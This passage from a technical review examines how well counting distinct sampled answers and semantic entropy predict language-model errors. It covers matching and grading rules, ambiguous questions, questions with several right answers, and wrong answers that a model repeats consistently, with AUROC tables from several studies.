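| Entailment, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Entailment, judged by a small inference model | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
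| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Embeddings, no fixed radius (HDBSCAN) | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The radius is the distance within which two embeddings count as neighbours, so it acts as a matching threshold. When responses had several meanings, the two entailment methods scored about the same on pairwise agreement, but GPT-4o-mini scored higher on mutual information. Embeddings with a small radius came close to both methods, but they were sensitive to the radius. Tripling it from 0.05 to 0.15 reduced mutual information from 0.71 to 0.27. McCabe and colleagues used the small inference model in their main experiments because it performed about as well as the language model at a lower cost. Unlike Kuhn and colleagues, they did not put the question in front of each answer.

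The last column covers questions for which the person put every response in one group, so every disagreement there is a false split. GPT-4o-mini split a fifth of these pairs and the inference model about a tenth. Agreement for the embedding method falls from 0.80 to 0.76 at the largest radius, even though a larger radius should only merge groups. This may be due to how the software handles responses with no neighbours. One person did all the sorting, so the results don't measure how often two people would disagree.

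Pairwise agreement is also a poor guide to errors in K. The penicillin answers form groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1. If a rule splits one answer from the Fleming group, it gets 5 of the 45 pairs wrong and K rises from 4 to 5. If it merges the other three groups, Florey, Chain and Bell, it also gets 5 pairs wrong, but K falls to 2. Pairwise agreement is 0.89 in both cases. Errors in a large group lower the agreement most because the group contains many pairs, while K counts each group once.

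### Different rules in the same score

Lin and colleagues tested how the choice of rule affects error prediction by changing the similarity used in the eigenvalue sum, their version of K that allows partial matches. They tried word overlap (the Jaccard measure), the probability of entailment, and 1 minus the probability of contradiction. GPT-3.5's grades stayed the same throughout, so the differences come from the similarity measure. These AUROC values are averages over four models, with twenty samples per question:

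| Questions | Count | Sum with word overlap | Sum with contradiction | Sum with entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.786 | 0.842 | 0.849 | 0.859 |
| CoQA | 0.588 | 0.726 | 0.751 | 0.758 |
| Natural Questions | 0.637 | 0.734 | 0.707 | 0.744 |

Entailment did better than word overlap in ten of the twelve combinations of model and question set, by 0.02 on average. Part of that lead may come from Lin and colleagues tuning a setting of the entailment model on 1,000 questions, since word overlap had no setting to tune.

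The gap between the count and the word-overlap sum is about five times as large, averaging 0.10. The count groups answers by entailment, so keeping the degrees of similarity evidently mattered more than whether answers were compared by wording or meaning. The count's loose entailment test may explain some of the gap, since it can merge unrelated answers. Lin and colleagues tried only one rule for the count, so their results don't show how much a stricter one would have helped.

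Some of their examples show where each similarity fails. In one, a model was asked why a plague in ancient Athens was so devastating, and its answers included "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". These answers don't contradict each other, so the contradiction version gave a low uncertainty score, while the entailment version gave a high one. Questions that begin with "why" tend to cause this failure, which may be why contradiction did worst of the three similarities on Natural Questions.

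Word overlap fails on a question about how a man was travelling. The ten answers all mean that he walked, so a reader counts one distinct answer. Their wordings include "by foot", "on foot", "walking", "walked", "with his legs" and "with his own feet". Exact match gives six distinct answers, and chaining matches with a word-overlap F1 of at least 0.5 gives four.

The strictest matching rule counts every different string as a separate answer. Kuhn and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a length-adjusted entropy of ungrouped strings. Grouping by meaning raised the AUROC from 0.802 to 0.828 on TriviaQA and from 0.753 to 0.767 on CoQA. McCabe and colleagues found the opposite with newer models. The entropy of ungrouped strings ranked third or fourth among their eleven measures, while semantic entropy ranked seventh or lower, even though both measures used token probabilities.

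Ties may explain this reversal. McCabe and colleagues' version of semantic entropy is 0 whenever all the answers fall into one group, so all such questions tie. The entropy of strings still varies between these questions, and a model may word an answer less consistently when it is less sure of it. Temperature is another possible cause. McCabe and colleagues sampled at 1.0, while Kuhn and colleagues mainly used 0.5 and found that on CoQA the ungrouped entropy did better at high temperatures.

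Matching words can therefore do well in a measure that keeps partial matches. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* uses such a measure, and McCabe and colleagues relate that it worked best with ROUGE-L, a similarity based on the longest series of words that two answers share in the same order. The measure needs no groups:

U = −(1/N) Σ_i log Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ),

where s_ij is the similarity between answers i and j, and τ controls how strongly high similarities dominate. With ten samples and τ = 1, the score is −3.30 if all the answers are identical, −2.92 if they split evenly between two answers with no words in common, and −2.46 if no two share a word. In McCabe and colleagues' own test, this measure with ROUGE-L ranked sixth. It did better than the raw count but worse than the eigenvalue sum and another graded measure, both of which used an entailment model. Since the formulas differ as well as the similarities,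 that ranking can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the formula.

Cole and colleagues report testing other matching rules only for the repetition score. They tried BEM and the sum of the F1 scores between the greedy answer and each sample, and neither meaningfully improved calibration. With ten samples, the repetition score needs only ten comparisons with the greedy answer, while the diversity score can depend on all 45 pairs of samples. In the penicillin example, switching from exact match to matching by meaning raises the repetition score of "Alexander Fleming" from 0.3 to 0.6 and the diversity score from 0.2 to 0.6. A better rule might therefore have helped the diversity score more, although PaLM's short answers probably left few differences in wording to correct.

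### When grouping and grading use similar rules

Experiments on error prediction use matching twice, once to group the samples and once to grade the model's answer against a reference. If both steps make the same mistakes, a score can appear to predict errors that the model never made.

Grading answers by exact match can make a worse matching rule score higher than a better one. Suppose a model answers every question correctly. For half of the questions, the answer can be worded in only one way. For the rest, it can be worded in twenty equally likely ways, only one of which matches the reference. Exact-match grading marks every answer in the first half right and 95% of those in the second half wrong. With ten samples per question, the number of distinct answers under exact matching is 1 for each question in the first half and averages 8 in the second, so it predicts the supposed errors with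 an AUROC of 0.98. A count by meaning is always 1, so its AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing.

Kuhn and colleagues repeated their evaluation with different grading rules, which gives some evidence of this effect in real data:

| Grading rule | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: semantic entropy | TriviaQA: ungrouped entropy | CoQA: accuracy | CoQA: semantic entropy | CoQA: ungrouped entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
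| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 50.6% | 0.828 | 0.802 | 82.4% | 0.767 | 0.753 |
| ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 45.6% | 0.835 | 0.810 | 76.6% | 0.738 | 0.729 |
| Exact match | 39.4% | 0.828 | 0.808 | 64.6% | 0.675 | 0.673 |

On TriviaQA, where the reference answers are mostly single words or short phrases, the grading rule had little effect on AUROC. On CoQA, where answers vary more, stricter grading reduced semantic entropy's lead from 0.014 to 0.002. Random grading errors would also shrink the lead, but it fell by more than four-fifths, while both measures' advantage over guessing fell by only about a third. One would expect this if exact-match grading favours a measure that responds to wording.

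The main experiment in "Semantic Uncertainty" graded answers with ROUGE-L, and one of the competing measures was the average ROUGE-L between samples. Any benefit from using the same rule to grade answers and to measure uncertainty would have gone to that measure. Semantic entropy still did better on TriviaQA, which makes the result more convincing.

Cole and colleagues used exact match both to compare samples and to grade answers, which makes their experiments more vulnerable to grading errors. This could also help explain why BEM brought no gain. Suppose that the greedy answer is "Sir Alexander Fleming" and the only reference is "Alexander Fleming". Exact match grades the answer as wrong, and only one of the ten penicillin samples matches it, for a repetition score of 0.1. A rule that matches answers by meaning raises the score to 0.6, which looks like overconfidence in a wrong answer. In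 such cases, better matching between samples doesn't improve the measured results unless the grading improves too.

Measured accuracy can depend heavily on the grading rule. When Li, Mondal and colleagues graded the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 on questions from Natural Questions, its accuracy was 4.4% by exact match, 51.6% by their own judge and 82.8% by a BERT model trained on Bulian and colleagues' ratings. Lin and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to grade a LLaMA 2 model on questions from the same collection and measured 44.1% accuracy. The prompts differed, but exact match probably rejected many right answers and the BERT model probably accepted many wrong ones.

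Grading by meaning still has this problem if the same judge also groups the samples. A judge that treats "more" and "less" as equivalent would put both in one group and mark "less" as right when the reference is "more". The model would then appear confident and correct, and the evaluation would count this as a success for the uncertainty score. Lin et al. and McCabe et al. reduce this risk by grouping with a small entailment model and grading with a much larger language model, though the two models may still share some errors.

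*Beyond Semantic Entropy* is harder to assess because, according to McCabe and colleagues, it graded answers with BERTScore, which, like ROUGE-L, gives higher scores to answers with similar words. Some of ROUGE-L's success in that paper may therefore come from its resemblance to the grading rule. BERTScore also agreed with Bulian and colleagues' raters on only 70% of pairs, less often than token F1. Human grades would avoid the overlap between matching and grading rules, but in these experiments people graded only small samples, to check the automatic grades used for the rest.

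## Varied answers that are right and repeated answers that are wrong

Even with a perfect matching rule and unlimited samples, the count would depend only on the model's answer distribution. Two questions can have the same answer distribution even though the model is right on one and wrong on the other.

The four equally likely answers to Question A could all be right, as with "Name one of the Beatles", or at most one could be, as with "In which year did Fleming discover penicillin?" The expected count is the same either way. Likewise, a model that always gives the same answer has K = 1 whether that answer is correct or a common misconception.

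### Questions with several right answers

*Why Don't You Know?* measures how much this matters in practice. Each of its 539 single-answer questions comes with two variants on the same subject. One variant accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The other is ambiguous because it leaves out a necessary detail, such as which building or which region it is about. GPT-5 marked any definite answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, since the model should have asked what the user meant. These are the AUROC values of the count:

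| Model | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.780 | 0.802 | 0.747 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.743 | 0.714 | 0.691 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.725 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.822 | 0.591 | 0.665 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.620 | 0.552 | 0.617 |

Allowing several right answers made little difference for the three smaller models, but it made the count little better than guessing for the two larger ones. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that a small model may know only one of the valid answers and repeat it, while a large model knows several and alternates between them. If so, the count becomes less useful as a model's knowledge grows, at least for questions like "Name a piece by Beethoven".

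Other uncertainty measures have the same weakness. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.819 on questions with one right answer to 0.519 on questions with several. All sixteen methods did worse on questions with several right answers when averaged over the five models.

### Checking the answers instead of comparing them

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, argue that the samples should be compared with the question instead of with each other. Their measure, PROBAR, is the probability that the model gives an adequate response. To estimate it, they draw N samples, have a classifier judge each one separately, and compute

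PROBAR ≈ (number of samples judged adequate)/N.

One of their examples is the question "What is a date?" Suppose four of ten samples describe a fruit, three a day in the calendar and three a romantic meeting. K is 3 and the diversity score is 0.7, but PROBAR is 1 because every answer fits some reading of the question. If all ten samples gave the same nonsensical answer, the diversity score would rise to 0.9 and PROBAR would fall to 0.

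They tested PROBAR on OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, drawing ten samples per question at a temperature of 1. The test questions came from three sources:

- Abg-COQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. The test set has 123 ambiguous and 123 unambiguous questions.
- AmbigQA, from which they took 1,070 ambiguous questions that the model had to answer from memory.
- The Provo Corpus, where the model predicts the next word of a passage. They used 100 passages, each with about 40 continuations written by people, and added 100 mismatched passages on which the model should fail.

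PROBAR predicted errors better than semantic entropy in nearly all of these tests, including those on unambiguous questions. It tied once on Abg-COQA and did not do better with the 13-billion-parameter model on AmbigQA. The OPT models' answers to AmbigQA questions differed mostly in wording, so they rarely had the variety of meanings that PROBAR is designed to handle.

A smaller test showed that better matching would not have closed the gap. For 50 ambiguous questions from Abg-COQA, Ilia and Aziz manually sorted the samples by meaning and graded the greedy answers. PROBAR with an automatic classifier still did better than semantic entropy with the hand-sorted groups, although the classifier agreed with human judgments on only about 76% of the samples.

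These results are weaker evidence about the count itself, because Ilia and Aziz divided each question's semantic entropy by the logarithm of its number of groups. After this adjustment, an even split between two answers gets the same score as ten different answers, so the measure loses most of the information in K. They made the adjustment because the unadjusted scores gave some misleading AUROC values.

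PROBAR's classifier can also add knowledge that the tested model lacks. For AmbigQA, a newer 22-billion-parameter model from Mistral judged OPT's answers using what it had learned in training. Some of PROBAR's advantage probably came from this added knowledge, which counting one model's samples can't provide. The method also needs a suitable classifier for each new task.

### Detecting ambiguous questions

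If ambiguity makes answers vary, a high count might at least be a sign that the user should clarify the question. The difficulty is that ignorance has the same effect. Cole and colleagues express the probability of an answer a to a question q as a sum over the possible interpretations d:

P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) P(d | q).

A model that gives two answers with a probability of 0.5 each might be uncertain which of two readings of the question is intended, but confident in its answer to each. It might also be confident about what the question means, but uncertain which of the two answers is correct. The expected number of distinct answers is the same in both cases.

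Cole and colleagues tried to predict which AmbigQA questions human raters had labelled ambiguous. They used the share of distinct answers among ten samples, K/N, and the share of samples that disagreed with the greedy answer. They also checked whether the model stated an interpretation before answering, and in a separate test they asked it directly whether each question was ambiguous.

The best of these methods was right 58% of the time, while labelling every question ambiguous would have been right 53% of the time. Cole and colleagues also report that no method's precision exceeded 53%, meaning that the questions it flagged were no more likely to be ambiguous than the rest. The 58% accuracy and the 53% limit on precision can't both be right for the same set of questions, because a method with a precision of at most 53% could be at most 53% accurate. Either way, the methods were at most slightly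 better than labelling every question ambiguous.

The labels may be part of the problem. Cole and colleagues point out that almost any question is ambiguous to some degree. People who ask "Where is the world cup going to be?" usually want to know the host country, but someone who lives there may want to know the cities. The answer to "Who won more games between the Packers and the Bears?" depends on the date.

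*Why Don't You Know?* avoids this problem because annotators checked that no reading of its ambiguous questions was clearly more likely than the others. For the three models that never asked for clarification, the AUROC values above and the number of errors determine how well the count separates ambiguous questions from single-answer questions that the model got right. The calculated AUROC is 0.67 for Gemma, 0.65 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.62 for GPT-4.1. Ambiguity therefore raises the count a little, but models often repeat the answer to one reading.

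Estimating ambiguity may help more than measuring variety better. In an example from *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a predictor trained on semantic entropy put the chance of a wrong answer to an ambiguous question at 73.8%, because it treated varied answers as a sign of error. Error prediction improved when the predictor also used a classifier's estimate of the probability that the question was ambiguous. This probability was more useful than the yes-or-no ambiguity labels in the data.

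### The same wrong answer every time

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* does not cover consistent mistakes. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied how common these mistakes are. They drew fifteen samples at a temperature of 0.5 and called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all fifteen samples matched its meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

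Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions, but their number of self-consistent errors was about the same or slightly higher. Counting distinct answers therefore misses a larger share of the errors that remain in larger models.

Tan and colleagues then measured how well several methods separated each type of error from right answers. These are their AUROC values for semantic entropy:

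| Model | SciQ: self-consistent | SciQ: inconsistent | TriviaQA: self-consistent | TriviaQA: inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The low values follow largely from the definition. Every self-consistent error has K = 1, the lowest possible count, so a right answer can tie with it but never have a lower count. The count's AUROC on the same samples therefore can't exceed 0.5, and it is 0.45 if 90% of the right answers also have K = 1. Other methods also performed worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of token probabilities fell from 0.85 on inconsistent errors to 0.62 on self-consistent ones.

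The share of errors that are self-consistent limits how well any measure of agreement can do overall. With the Llama values for TriviaQA, semantic entropy would have an AUROC of about 0.82 if a quarter of the errors were self-consistent and 0.72 if half were. The count does not necessarily get steadily worse as models improve. Among the five models in *Why Don't You Know?*, the count's AUROC on single-answer questions was lowest for the most accurate model, GPT-4.1, but highest for the second most accurate, Llama 3.3 70B.

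*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. With five samples per question, the average entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. Classifiers that use the model's internal activations reached 0.77 to 0.92. However, Park and Cho measured an AUROC of 0.88 on TruthfulQA with sixteen ordinary samples from Llama 3 8B. The two experiments differed in several ways, but the second shows that measures of agreement do not always perform as poorly on such questions as they did in the first.

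### Why more samples do not help

Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues call self-consistent would split into several answers with more sampling. An answer with a probability of 0.9 has a 21% chance of appearing in all fifteen samples, and a later sample might differ. But right answers with the same probability would also split.

Suppose a model answers each of two questions one way 95% of the time and another way 5% of the time. Its more common answer is right on the first question and wrong on the second. For either question, ten samples include both answers 40% of the time, and a hundred samples include both more than 99% of the time. Counting distinct answers therefore can't distinguish the two questions at any sample size. More samples give a more precise estimate of the model's answer distribution, but that distribution doesn't determine whether an answer is true.

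Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, describe this as the difference between random and systematic error. More sampling can reduce random variation but not an error that all the samples share. It can also lower accuracy if a system submits the most common answer. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote among eleven samples is right only 25% of the time.

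New information must come from another source, such as a document, a person or another model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. So they had a second model read the first model's answer and trained a small classifier on the second model's internal activations. They then combined its score with that of a similar classifier trained on the first model. Adding the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

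This requires graded training examples and access to the activations of both models. Someone who sees only text could instead look for disagreement between the answers of two different models, which would reveal many errors that one model repeats but not misconceptions that both share.

### Diagnosing the cause from the answers

The wording of the samples can suggest why they disagree. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Some samples name Robert Borden and mention that he served until July, while others name Arthur Meighen and say he took office in July. The model can evidently produce the relevant facts, and its answers differ because the question does not specify a month.

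Nan and colleagues automate this kind of reading. They draw ten answers to each question and keep only the questions whose answers vary a lot, using an entropy threshold of 0.89. A second language model, usually OpenAI's o1-mini, then reads the question and all ten answers and attributes the disagreement to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both.

To test these labels, they clarified each question, sampled again and measured how far the entropy fell. It should fall most where ambiguity was the cause:

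| Model and questions | Labelled ambiguous | Labelled both | Labelled knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AmbigQA | 37% | 28% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5, AmbigQA | 42% | 32% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B, OpenBookQA | 67% | 54% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5, OpenBookQA | 28% | 24% | 24% |

The order is as expected, but the differences are modest. Clarification also reduced entropy considerably where the label was a knowledge gap. Part of every reduction may be due to chance, because Nan and colleagues selected questions whose first ten answers were unusually varied, and a second set of ten would tend to be less varied anyway. They acknowledge that they can't measure how often the diagnosis is correct without true labels.

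When the diagnosis is a knowledge gap, the second model also outputs the missing fact or concept, which becomes the query for a web search. With the search results added to the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on difficult physics questions with varied answers rose from 30% to 72%, and Llama 3 8B's rose from 28% to 35%. These gains are only indirect evidence that the diagnoses were right, because a relevant passage might have helped even if they were wrong. In a manual check of 40 physics and chemistry questions, 23 answers were still wrong after the search, usually because of faulty logic or calculation. The entropy threshold removes repeated wrong answers at the start, so the method never examines them.

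### How many answers a prompt should have

Another way to interpret a count is to compare it with the number of answers that the prompt allows. Four distinct answers are a warning sign for a question about a date, but not for a request to name one of the Beatles. Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Space Size*, formalise this comparison as

model's range = correct range + error,

where the range is the number of meaningfully different outputs. A positive error means that the model produces too many different answers, as when it invents facts, and a negative error means that it produces too few, as when all its poems sound alike.

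The correct range of answers is hard to state for most prompts, but it is often clear which of two prompts has the larger range. "Name a land animal" allows more answers than "What is the fastest land animal?", and "Write an email" allows more than "Write an email to Dan". Yu and colleagues built 9,300 such pairs. They computed each measure from ten samples and checked how often it gave the broader prompt the higher score, which would happen half the time by chance.

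Semantic entropy ordered between 48% and 58% of the pairs correctly, depending on the model. The best measure for each model was always a version of EigenScore, which ordered 60% to 75% correctly. EigenScore converts the answers into embeddings and takes the logarithm of the determinant of their covariance matrix, which is larger when the answers spread out in more directions. Yu and colleagues did not test the number of distinct answers, K, but it would probably do badly on the writing tasks. Ten emails will usually all differ, so K would be 10 for both prompts in a pair, and they score a tie as a failure.

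These percentages depend on the models as well as the measures. If a model writes nearly the same poem for every prompt, even a perfect measure of its range will order some pairs wrongly. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did better than the 8-billion-parameter version on seven of the eight measures.

Yu and colleagues also applied the measures to 1,740 prompts, some of which needed clarification. One version of EigenScore was significantly higher on average for those prompts in all five models, while semantic entropy was significantly higher in two. A significant difference in averages can still be little help in judging a single prompt. If the two groups were equal in size and the scores roughly followed a bell curve, the largest difference would correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.59.

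Comparing ranges does not detect repeated errors either. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a factual question has the correct range of one.

### The case for counting answers to factual questions

Researchers who use these measures can reply that the measures are meant for short factual questions with one right answer. Ilia and Aziz accept this defence. They consider semantic entropy limited rather than flawed, because it suits only cases where right answers differ just in wording. *Why Don't You Know?* likewise concludes that existing methods work best on clear questions with a single answer, where the count usually separates wrong answers from right ones well above chance.

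Nan and colleagues add some support from a preliminary test on 200 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. They used the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer, a measure closely related to the number of distinct answers. For Llama 3 8B, this share had an AUROC of 0.745, compared with 0.613 for stated confidence and 0.520 for a score based on token probabilities. For GPT-4o, its AUROC was 0.693, compared with 0.641 for stated confidence.

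The restriction is easy to satisfy when a developer controls the questions, as in a system that extracts dates from documents, but harder when users type whatever they like. Natural Questions consists of real searches, and Cole and colleagues note that AmbigQA's raters found more than half of the ones they examined to be underspecified. When *Why Don't You Know?* mixed all three types of question, the count's average prediction rejection ratio fell from 0.448 to 0.308, which is still better than refusing questions at random.

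Repeated errors remain a problem even under this restriction, because Tan and colleagues found them on ordinary factual questions. But a high count is much stronger evidence of error than a low count is of correctness. If only one answer can be right and answers are matched correctly, ten samples with eight distinct answers include at least seven wrong ones. If all ten give the same answer (K = 1), they may all be right or all be wrong.
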